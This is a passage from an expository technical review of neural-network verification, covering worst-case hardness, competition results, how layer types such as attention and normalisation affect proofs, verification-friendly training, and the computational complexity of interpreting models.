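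Results from the annual competition VNN-COMP give a sense of how much splitting helps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a deliberately basic entry, SuperSimple, that looks for counterexamples and propagates linear bounds but never splits. It proved 54 of the ACAS Xu queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which also uses linear bounds but adds branch and bound, proved 139.

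### The worst case

The 2017 Reluplex paper by Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check by running it through the network, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem in NP. No known method solves all such problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which is an open question.

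The argument shows that a network can encode a logic puzzle. The standard puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "A or B or C". One way to encode it needs only a single hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause "A or B or C" becomes the neuron

ReLU(1 − A − B − C)

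which outputs 1 if all three are false and 0 if any is true. For "not A", the formula uses 1 − A in place of A. Inputs such as 0.5 would be neither true nor false, so each variable also gets two neurons that compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

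Making a network shallow does not avoid the problem. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs flaws in the original proof and shows that the hardness remains with one hidden layer and simple properties.

NP-completeness does not establish how fast the difficulty grows, so finer estimates rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The encoding above uses one neuron per clause and two per variable. Under the hypothesis, verifying some networks with k hidden neurons therefore takes time exponential in k. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) also uses the hypothesis to argue that simple enumeration is essentially the best possible method for several questions about two-layer networks.

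These estimates lost their support in October 2026, when an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The NP-completeness result still stands because it never depended on the hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't automatically provide a fast verifier. A method that beats exponential time can still be much slower than polynomial time, and translating a network into a 3-SAT puzzle may make the problem far larger.

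NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases, which engineers may never encounter. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

### From Reluplex to current tools

Reluplex extended the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming, to handle ReLUs. It lets a neuron's input and output violate the ReLU function at first, repairs the violations one by one, and splits into cases only for neurons that keep needing repair. This allowed Katz and colleagues to verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. They specified ten properties for ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues report that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and that some queries never finished.

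The competition now checks four of those properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 queries. In 2026, three tools settled all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per query, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds. ACAS Xu was about as hard a problem as verification tools could handle in 2017, but it is now easy for the best ones.

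The competition has grown as well. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries, or 94%. This slightly overstates the tool's reach, because 1,080 of the queries concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Without those, the share is 91%.

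The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on six of the benchmarks. For MetaRoom (a benchmark of indoor object recognition) and VGG-16 (an image classifier), the time is the average allowed per query.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
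| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | about 3.5 minutes | 99 of 100 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The largest network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of it and only 62% of the transformers' properties. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the organisers of the transformer benchmark removed the queries that a basic method could prove easily. Attention also involves operations that are harder to verify than ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but the benchmark leaves out inputs with known counterexamples, so it is a poor test of whether a reported proof is right. ACT also had ten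 answers marked wrong elsewhere in the competition.

### What matters besides the parameter count

VGG-16 is manageable partly because its input regions can be small. The queries range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and changing one pixel probably leaves most neurons stable. The MetaRoom regions are also tiny, with the camera moving about a hundredth of a millimetre or turning 0.00025 degrees. These proofs apply to large networks, but they cover much less than a safety engineer would want to know about a moving robot.

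Networks that compute the same function can have different numbers of unstable neurons. Suppose a neuron's input s always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is stable and outputs s. The expression ReLU(s − 2) − ReLU(2 − s) + 2 gives the same result, but both of its neurons are unstable. The VNN-COMP benchmark ReluSplitter applies this idea to rewrite networks so that they are harder to verify but compute the same function. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 of the benchmark's queries, while SuperSimple settled 52.

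Training also affects how hard proofs are, because it determines the weights and therefore which neurons are unstable. One VNN-COMP benchmark draws on a larger experiment with image classifiers trained to be provably robust. For each classifier, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to settle each of 10,000 robustness queries. The table shows the share of queries it could not settle for a standard network and a wider version.

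| Images | Allowed change per pixel | Standard width | Wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

Widening the networks roughly doubled the failures in two of the three comparisons but made no difference in the other. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for the larger change were also easier to settle, although each pixel could vary four times as much. Training can therefore matter more than both network size and region size, though robust training usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

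The difficulty also depends on the verifier. König ran eight complete verifiers, at their default settings, on 79 image classifiers. For ReLU networks that read handwritten digits, at least one of three GPU-based verifiers settled 2,308 of 2,500 queries, but only 948 were settled by all three. An engineer whose proof attempt fails should therefore try another verifier before concluding that the network is too complex.

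### Controllers that act repeatedly

All these results concern a single pass through a network. A controller runs repeatedly, and each action changes its next input, so any looseness in the bounds carries into the next step. Tools can verify only much smaller networks in this setting. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 such problems. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

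One problem involves a system related to ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. It uses nine networks with only 100 hidden neurons each. The tools checked the next ten seconds for each of four starting climb rates. If the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved that the aircraft stayed apart for two of the rates and found violations for the other two. If the pilot always chose the worst permitted acceleration, only one of the four rates was safe.

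The tool CORA attempted 23 queries and settled 20 as stated. It proved another, about balancing a pole on a cart, only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its original width. It left two open, including a spacecraft docking problem that no tool has solved in full. Simulations of the docking controller look stable, but CORA's bounds on the spacecraft's position grow until they are useless. The controller has just two hidden layers, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety condition.

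The size of the starting region can also decide whether a proof succeeds. For a quadrotor with six uncertain starting values, CORA proved in 33 seconds that the controller reaches its target height and stays there. Another tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only when each starting range was a hundredth of the original width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

A navigation problem gives the clearest evidence of how training affects verification, because its two controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained to be robust. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one.

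### Proofs about the program that runs

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers. But a computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Two devices that run the same network may add its terms in different orders and produce slightly different outputs.

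*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives an example with the SoftSign activation function, x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In 32-bit code, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing therefore fails for the program, even though it is correct for the ideal network. The error is tiny, but rounding errors can build up over many operations, and earlier studies found them large enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs.

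Engineers could instead verify the program code, including its rounding, but the available tools are not ready for this. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single activation functions to networks of 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. For now, it is more practical to bound the total rounding error separately and prove that the ideal network satisfies the property by more than that amount. This leaves less room for loose bounds, so the proof is also harder for deep networks.

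Rounding also affects the verifiers, which can contain bugs too. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

For a safety case, it therefore helps if the verifier produces a certificate that a simpler, trusted program can check. For each case in the search, the certificate gives multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. Certificates can be extremely large because they must cover every case. Isac and colleagues removed steps the final proof did not need, which reduced certificate size by 37% to 82% on average across their benchmarks and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. A certificate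 guards against mistakes in the verifier's reasoning, but if that reasoning assumes exact arithmetic, engineers still have to account for rounding in the deployed program.

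## Which layer types and connections help or hinder proof?

Two networks of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, because a verifier handles some operations exactly and has to approximate others. An operation is easy if its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. It is harder but manageable if it becomes a weighted sum once its inputs are split into a few cases, as a ReLU does. The hardest operations are curved functions and those that multiply or divide uncertain values by one another.

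### Weighted sums and pooling

A fully connected layer without its activation function is a weighted sum, so linear bounds pass through it with no loss. Interval arithmetic does worse because it adds up the inputs' uncertainty. If 100 inputs are each uncertain by ±0.01 and every weight is 1 or −1, the output is uncertain by ±1. Setting weights to zero reduces the output's uncertainty.

A convolutional layer is also a weighted sum, and an equivalent fully connected layer can always replace it (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018, *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*). Its low parameter count is therefore a misleading guide to how hard it is to verify. A 3-by-3 filter that produces a 28-by-28 output has only 10 parameters, but if a ReLU follows, the verifier must handle up to 784 unstable neurons. However, each output depends on only nine inputs,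 so less uncertainty accumulates in it.

Vision networks often shrink an image by pooling neighbouring values. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so it adds no case splits for the verifier. Max pooling keeps the largest value, and since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), choosing the largest of four values is like adding three ReLUs. The verifier doesn't need to split cases if one value's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of the others.

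### Curved activation functions

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. GELU, which is common in transformers, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. Both functions stay curved however often a verifier splits their input range. But halving the range cuts the largest gap between the curve and a straight line joining its ends to about a quarter, so the verifier can keep splitting until the remaining error is small enough.

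*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) applies this idea to several curved functions, including sigmoid and GELU. Its method precomputes good places to split and stores them in a lookup table. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

A curved activation function can also help proof. The sigmoid's output changes by at most a quarter as much as its input, so it shrinks the uncertainty it receives, while a ReLU can pass it on in full. The sigmoid also always rises, so its values at the two ends of an input range are exact bounds on its output. GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises, so a verifier must also check whether the range includes that minimum.

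### Normalisation

Normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network, which makes training more stable. After training, batch normalisation subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that each output then depends only on its own input, scaled by a fixed factor. Engineers can merge this operation into the neighbouring layer of weights, so it makes proof no harder.

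Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, computes the mean and standard deviation from the current values each time it runs. Every output therefore depends on every input, and the verifier must divide by an uncertain number. With two values, the operation returns 1 for the larger and −1 for the smaller (ignoring any learned rescaling and the tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Swapping inputs of 0.01 and −0.01 therefore changes each input by only 0.02 but each output by 2.

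Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so naive interval arithmetic may give no finite bound if the interval for the standard deviation includes zero. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that when a layer normalises d values, none of the results can exceed √(d − 1) in size. For 512 values this limit is about 22.6, which is loose because the typical size is about 1.

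### Why attention loosens bounds

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or patches of an image. For each token, attention computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It scores a pair of tokens by multiplying the entries of one token's query by the matching entries of the other's key and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Attention therefore multiplies uncertain quantities twice, first queries by keys and then weights by values.

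If a query entry and a key entry both lie between 9 and 11, their sum lies between 18 and 22, a range of width 4. Their product lies between 81 and 121, a range of width 40. Addition adds the two uncertainties, while multiplication scales each one by the size of the other number.

The verifier also loses precision when it replaces the product with a linear bound. A sum is already linear, but the graph of a product is a saddle. One valid upper bound, the plane 11q + 9k − 99, gives 103 at q = 11 and k = 9, where the true product is 99. If both ranges were twice as wide, this gap of 4 would grow to 16. A score sums many such products, often 64, and their errors can accumulate.

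*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used planes of this kind in the first verification method for transformers. A second plane, 9q + 11k − 99, is exact where the first plane is least accurate, and vice versa. Taking the lower of the two planes everywhere would cut the largest gap from 4 to 1, but the resulting surface has a fold, so it is not linear. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) expresses this fold with a ReLU, since the lower of planes A and B is A − ReLU(A − B). The method can then use established ways of bounding ReLUs, which here amount to taking a weighted average of the two planes and tuning the weights for each product.

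Softmax adds another source of error. It replaces each score s with e^s and divides by the sum of these exponentials. With two tokens whose scores both lie between −1 and 1, the first token's weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If a verifier bounds the numerator and denominator separately, it gets a range from 0.07 to 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Given a range for each score and a fixed number to multiply each weight by, it computes the lowest possible total. The minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its range. For 49 tokens, that leaves about 563 trillion combinations, but the paper proves that only 50 need checking once the fixed numbers are sorted. No method that uses only the score ranges can give a tighter bound. The remaining error comes mainly from ignoring that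 the scores depend on each other and on the values, since all of them come from the same input.

### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the same uncertain quantity reaches the sum by two paths. Take a block that computes

y = x − 0.5 · ReLU(x)

for x between 0 and 1. The ReLU is always on, so y is simply 0.5x and lies between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic combines a range of 0 to 1 with a range of −0.5 to 0 and concludes that y lies between −0.5 and 1. It has counted x twice, as if x could be 0 on one path and 1 on the other.

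The error grows when such blocks are stacked. After ten blocks, the true output lies between 0 and about 0.001, but the computed interval runs from −5 to 1. From the second block on, the input interval includes negative values, so the verifier treats stable neurons as unstable.

Symbolic bounds fix this by keeping x in the formula. The verifier writes the block as x − 0.5x and simplifies it to 0.5x before putting in the range of x. Xiao and colleagues used this kind of cancellation for neurons known to be always on. In the third layer of their digit classifiers, it reduced the overcount of unstable neurons from 128.5% to at most 36.8%.

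Cancellation is only partial when an unstable ReLU lies on one of the paths, because the verifier can then only bound that path's output between two lines. Skip connections still don't seriously hinder current tools. The CIFAR-100 classifiers in the 2026 competition use them throughout and have up to 19 convolutional layers, and α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the queries about these networks.

### Recurrence

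Verifiers generally work on networks without loops, so they unroll a recurrent layer into one copy for each time step. A layer of 50 neurons that runs for 100 steps becomes a network of 5,000 neurons in 100 layers. The number of parameters stays the same because every copy uses the same weights.

Each copy of the recurrent layer also starts from the loose bounds of the copy before it. Bounds that widen by 10% at every step are 117 times as wide after 50 steps, while bounds that narrow by 10% at every step shrink to 0.5% of their original width. A layer that dampens its previous state is therefore much easier to verify than one that amplifies it. LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, also multiply uncertain quantities together at every step, much as attention does.

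Unrolling a recurrent layer proves nothing about steps beyond the last copy. For a system that runs indefinitely, engineers need an invariant, which is a region that the system can never leave once inside. For example, suppose a layer computes h → 0.5h + x, where the input x is between −1 and 1. If h is between −2 and 2, the next h is too, so h stays in that range at every later step. Finding such a region for a large network is difficult.

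### Training networks that are easier to verify

Xiao and colleagues trained networks for ease of proof as well as accuracy. During training, they computed a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's input. The product l × u is negative only if the neuron counts as unstable. They added a penalty for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + l × u)

This loss term is close to 1 for a clearly unstable neuron and close to −1 for a clearly stable one, so minimizing it during training pushes neurons towards stability.

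They also made the networks sparser by using a penalty to push weights towards zero, then pruning every weight smaller than 0.001. They replaced ReLUs that rarely switched. A neuron that was on for fewer than 10% of training images became a constant zero, and one that was off for fewer than 10% lost its ReLU. The table shows the effect on a digit classifier with two convolutional layers when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by 0.1. Each row adds a method to those above it.

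| Training method | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on deliberately altered images | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 seconds |
| Penalty on weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 seconds |
| Pruning of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 seconds |
| Pruning of ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 seconds |
| Penalty on unstable neurons | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 seconds |

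(The first row had a limit of an hour per image and covers only 100 images, while the others had two minutes and cover 10,000.)

Most of the gain came from sparsity. The stability penalty then made proofs 4 to 13 times faster on digits, depending on the size of the allowed change, but only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10 colour photographs. For the largest change tested on those photographs, 8/255 per pixel, the penalty raised the share of images proved robust from 7% to 20%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 51% to 40%.

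Network size still affected how many images the verifier could prove robust. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.3, it proved 80.7% of images robust for the small network but only 59.6% for a larger one. The larger network withstood a strong attack on slightly more images (93.3% against 92.1%), so it was probably at least as robust but harder to prove so.

Later work gives the stability penalty only mixed support. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, compared it with two ordinary kinds of adversarial training on three digit classifiers, at three sizes of input change. The penalty produced the lowest share of stable neurons, or tied for the lowest, in all nine comparisons. Their own method trains neurons to keep the same on or off state across nearby inputs. In one case, verification took an average of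 8.7 seconds with their method, compared with 39.1 seconds with the stability penalty.

Liu's group was testing a rival to Xiao's stability training, and its figures for the older method are surprisingly low. For a network of about 170,000 parameters that appears to have the same design as Xiao's, Liu's group proved 3.9% of images robust to a change of 0.3, while Xiao's group had reported 80.7%. Liu's group used a newer verifier and the same two-minute limit. Its network was also more accurate (99.2% against 97.3%), so it may have had a weaker penalty or less pruning. Combining the two methods raised the proven share to 79% but lowered accuracy to 96.4%. These results suggest that stability training works, but that its success depends heavily on the settings and on how much accuracy the developer will give up.

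### Designs that make proof simple

Other designs guarantee a useful property before training begins. A network is monotonic if raising an input can never lower the output. One way to ensure this is to allow no negative weights between neurons and use an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU or sigmoid. Over a range of inputs, the output is then highest when every input is at its maximum and lowest when every input is at its minimum, so running the network on those two points gives exact bounds, however many layers it has.

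Building monotonicity into a network suits only tasks where the direction of each effect is known, as when a higher speed always means a longer braking distance. Engineers can also train an ordinary network and check monotonicity afterwards. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark from Collins Aerospace with three convolutional networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Its queries include checks for monotonicity near particular inputs, and seven tools settled all 62 queries.

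Another approach limits each layer's norm to 1, which keeps the network's Lipschitz constant at or below 1. A tool like the one in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which multiplies the layers' norms, can then prove robustness around an input by running the network once and checking that the winning score leads by enough. Skip connections can break this bound, because x + f(x) can double a change even if f does not magnify it. Averaging x and f(x) instead of adding them avoids this.

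Proofs that rely on a fixed limit to how much a layer can magnify a change in its input do not work for ordinary attention. Attention multiplies quantities that depend on the input, so the effect of changing one grows with the other, and no single limit holds for all inputs. *LipShiFT* (2025) therefore replaces attention in a vision transformer with a fixed shift of features that has no parameters and cannot magnify a change. This makes the model certifiable, but the model can no longer choose which parts of the image to combine based on their content, which is the main purpose of attention.

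Decision trees have no curves. Each leaf gives a constant answer for a box of inputs, so a verifier only has to check the leaves that overlap the input region being verified. An ensemble that adds up many trees is harder to verify because each case is a combination of leaves, one from each tree. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8¹⁰⁰ conceivable combinations, although most are impossible because their leaves contradict each other. Verifying ensembles is NP-hard, since a tree with three splits can represent one clause of a 3-SAT problem.

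### Transformers and vision models in 2025 and 2026

The two image-classifying transformers in the 2026 competition have two and three layers, with three attention units in each, and are only about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10. Their benchmark dates from 2023, and Kaulen and colleagues also included it in the 2025 edition. Its designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make the models easier to verify. The 123 proofs by α,β-CROWN cover changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

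Much larger transformers can be verified when few inputs vary. Another benchmark joins an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the generated picture. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers, but they take only five inputs: a distance and four numbers that vary the scene. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 queries, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12. The proofs cover only pictures the generator can produce, so they are weak evidence of how the network would behave with a real camera.

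For text, Liu, Zhang and Zhao verified ten models, with up to six layers, that classify reviews as positive or negative. Two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model. The proofs cover limited changes to the numbers that represent a single word, with the rest of the sentence fixed. With six layers, the new bounds proved robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as those the 2020 method could handle, while with one layer the two methods were often about equal. However, a synonym's numbers may lie outside the proved range. The standard models also used a simplified normalisation that does not divide by the standard deviation.

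None of the competition's 1,080 text queries requires a proof about attention layers. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only a small classifier that reads the list. The proof doesn't show whether the language model represented the sentence well.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested their exact softmax bound on small image models with a single attention layer. When the models had to tell handwritten zeros from ones and each pixel could change by up to 0.03, the bound raised the share of correctly classified images proved robust from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. When they added the other parts of a transformer block, except layer normalisation, and used photographs of clothing with a change of up to 0.02, the share of all images proved robust rose from 5.6% to 14.0%. The gains are large, but most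 of these ten-class predictions remained unproved even for a single block.

Exact methods are even more limited. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) made exact verification possible by replacing softmax with sparsemax, a similar function that is piecewise linear. These transformers were generally more accurate than plain networks of similar size but tended to be less robust. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an exact method for the first attention layer that checks every corner of the input region. It is practical for up to 16 dimensions, or 65,536 corners, and each extra dimension doubles the number of corners.

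Verification of object detectors is also at an early stage. The detector in the 2026 competition is a simplified version of the widely used YOLO design, with a much smaller main network and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. A query counts as proved if at least one predicted box still identifies the right object. That box could be in the wrong place, which would be unacceptable in a driving system.

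None of these proofs comes close to covering a large language model or a car's full perception system. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that researchers working on large language models have turned to other guarantees, such as certifying a filter around the model, estimating failure rates statistically, or monitoring actions as they happen. These can be useful, but they do not prove how the network itself behaves for every input in a region.

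| Component | Difficulty for proof | Available remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected or convolutional layer | Low: linear bounds are exact | Sparse weights |
| ReLU | Moderate: two cases for each unstable neuron | Stability training, pruning |
| Sigmoid, GELU | Moderate to high: never exactly straight | Repeated splitting at precomputed points |
| Max pooling | Moderate: several cases for each output | Average pooling |
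| Batch normalisation | Very low: fixed after training | Merge into the neighbouring layer |
| Layer normalisation | High: divides by an uncertain number | Batch normalisation, or no division |
| Products in attention | High: error grows with both ranges | Tuned planes, or a fixed shift in place of attention |
| Softmax | High: every weight depends on every score | Exact bound from score ranges, or sparsemax |
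| Skip connection | Low to moderate: intervals count the input twice | Symbolic bounds |
| Recurrence | High: looseness builds up over time | Damped layers, invariants |
| Tree ensemble | Low for one tree, high for many | Fewer and smaller trees |

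## What makes a small model understandable, and when does size end that?

A person can understand a model in several ways, some of which may not be possible with a large model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has a meaning that someone could put into words, such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure rather than the finished model. For example, someone may be able to prove that training will reach a unique solution.

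An explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. A short rule list is automatically faithful because it is its own explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation may be plausible but wrong about what the model computes.

### When simple types of model stop being simple

Lipton argues that linear models and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, despite their reputation. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need almost 14 hours to work out one prediction from a linear model with 10,000 inputs, so the model is not simulatable. It is also not decomposable if its inputs are engineered quantities, such as the logarithm of a ratio of two moving averages. Lipton points out that linear models often need such inputs to perform as well as a neural network does on raw data. This moves the complexity from the model into the preparation of its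 inputs.

Even a weight on a plain input can mislead. The association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

A person can follow a decision tree for one case without being able to understand the whole tree. A balanced tree with 4,096 leaves reaches any prediction after 12 yes-or-no questions, which takes a minute or so by hand. But the tree contains 4,095 questions, too many for anyone to keep in mind and work out how it behaves in general. Lipton therefore suggests that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

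Additive models, which add up one curve for each input, often stay decomposable after they have become tedious to simulate. In a model with 30 inputs, a doctor can check the curve for age without adding up the other 29. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) therefore treats the two properties separately. It limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable, but classes additive models as decomposable.

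*Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. Hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively, so fewer of them had died. Using the model to decide whom to admit would have endangered patients with asthma, but its developers could inspect its parts, find the asthma effect and remove it.

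### Questions a computer can answer

Someone who can't follow a whole model may still want to answer a specific question about it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing types of model by how hard such questions are for a computer to answer. It considers models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

Suppose a car's emergency brake engages when there is an obstacle ahead and the car is either moving fast or on a wet road. If the car is moving fast towards an obstacle on a dry road, the brake engages. Changing one input is enough to reverse this decision, because the brake would not engage without the obstacle. The smallest sufficient set is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Here it has two inputs, the obstacle and the high speed. The obstacle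 alone is not sufficient, because a slow car on a dry road would not brake.

A scoring rule can express the same policy by assigning two points for an obstacle, one for high speed and one for a wet road, and braking at three or more. This form makes the smallest sufficient set easy to find. When there is an obstacle, the speed is high and the road is dry, changing the obstacle input would lower the score by two points and changing the speed would lower it by one, while changing the road would raise it. The method fixes the inputs one at a time, starting with the one whose change would lower the score most, until the others can no longer bring the score below three. With only the obstacle fixed, the score could fall to two, but with the speed fixed as well, it stays at three or above. This works for any number of inputs because each adds its points independently.

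A tiny neural network can also compute the policy. Let its one hidden neuron be

h = ReLU(1 − fast − wet)

and let the brake operate if obstacle − h is at least 1. With an obstacle and high speed, h is zero whether the road is wet or dry, so the brake operates and the two inputs are again sufficient. With only the obstacle fixed, h could be 1 and the brake would stay off. But the neuron mixes its inputs: changing the speed matters on a dry road and makes no difference on a wet one. There is no longer a fixed order of importance to sort by. With three inputs one can try all eight combinations, but 30 inputs have over a billion combinations and over a billion possible sets to test.

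Barceló and colleagues prove how hard each question is in the worst case. "Fast" in the table means polynomial time.

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
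| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the rest give a "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is the complement of an NP-complete one, so a counterexample is easy to check, but showing that none exists is hard. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions rather than finding one. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is thought to remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. Finding the smallest sufficient set for a network falls in this class because there are exponentially many sets to consider and even checking one is hard.

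These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks, provided that P ≠ NP and some related conjectures hold. They don't rank trees against linear models, since each is easier for one of the questions. They also don't measure human understanding. A computer can instantly sort the weights of a linear model with a million inputs, but no person could follow the model. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one.

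The effect of depth is harder to establish, because the questions in the table are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore use a finer theory, which measures how the difficulty grows when the number of inputs to change is small and the network is large. They find that the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. The result covers networks whose weights have few digits, and it depends on an unproved assumption that a certain hierarchy of problem classes never collapses. It is evidence that depth matters in principle, but it gives engineers no reason to expect that adding one layer to a six-layer network will cause problems.

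### One decision or the whole model

Explaining a whole model can be easier than explaining a single decision. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study sets of input features that are enough to determine a model's output in every case. For a decision tree, finding the smallest such set is fast, while finding the smallest set that determines one decision is NP-complete. For a neural network, the problem drops from Σ₂ᵖ-complete for one decision to coNP-complete for the whole model.

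A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets of inputs, while a whole model has exactly one. A program can find the model's set by discarding unnecessary inputs in any order. For a network, this takes one verifier call per input, which may be feasible if each call is feasible.

For linear models it is the other way round. Explaining one decision is fast, but the global question of whether an input can ever affect a decision is coNP-complete. Suppose an alarm gives 10 points for each of two inputs and 1 point for a third, and sounds at 10. The third input never matters, even though its weight isn't zero. If the alarm sounds at 11 instead, the third input can decide the outcome. With hundreds of different weights, it may be very hard to tell whether any combination of inputs brings the score close enough to the threshold for a small weight to matter. So reading the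 list of weights is not enough to know which inputs can affect a decision.

### Proved explanations for networks

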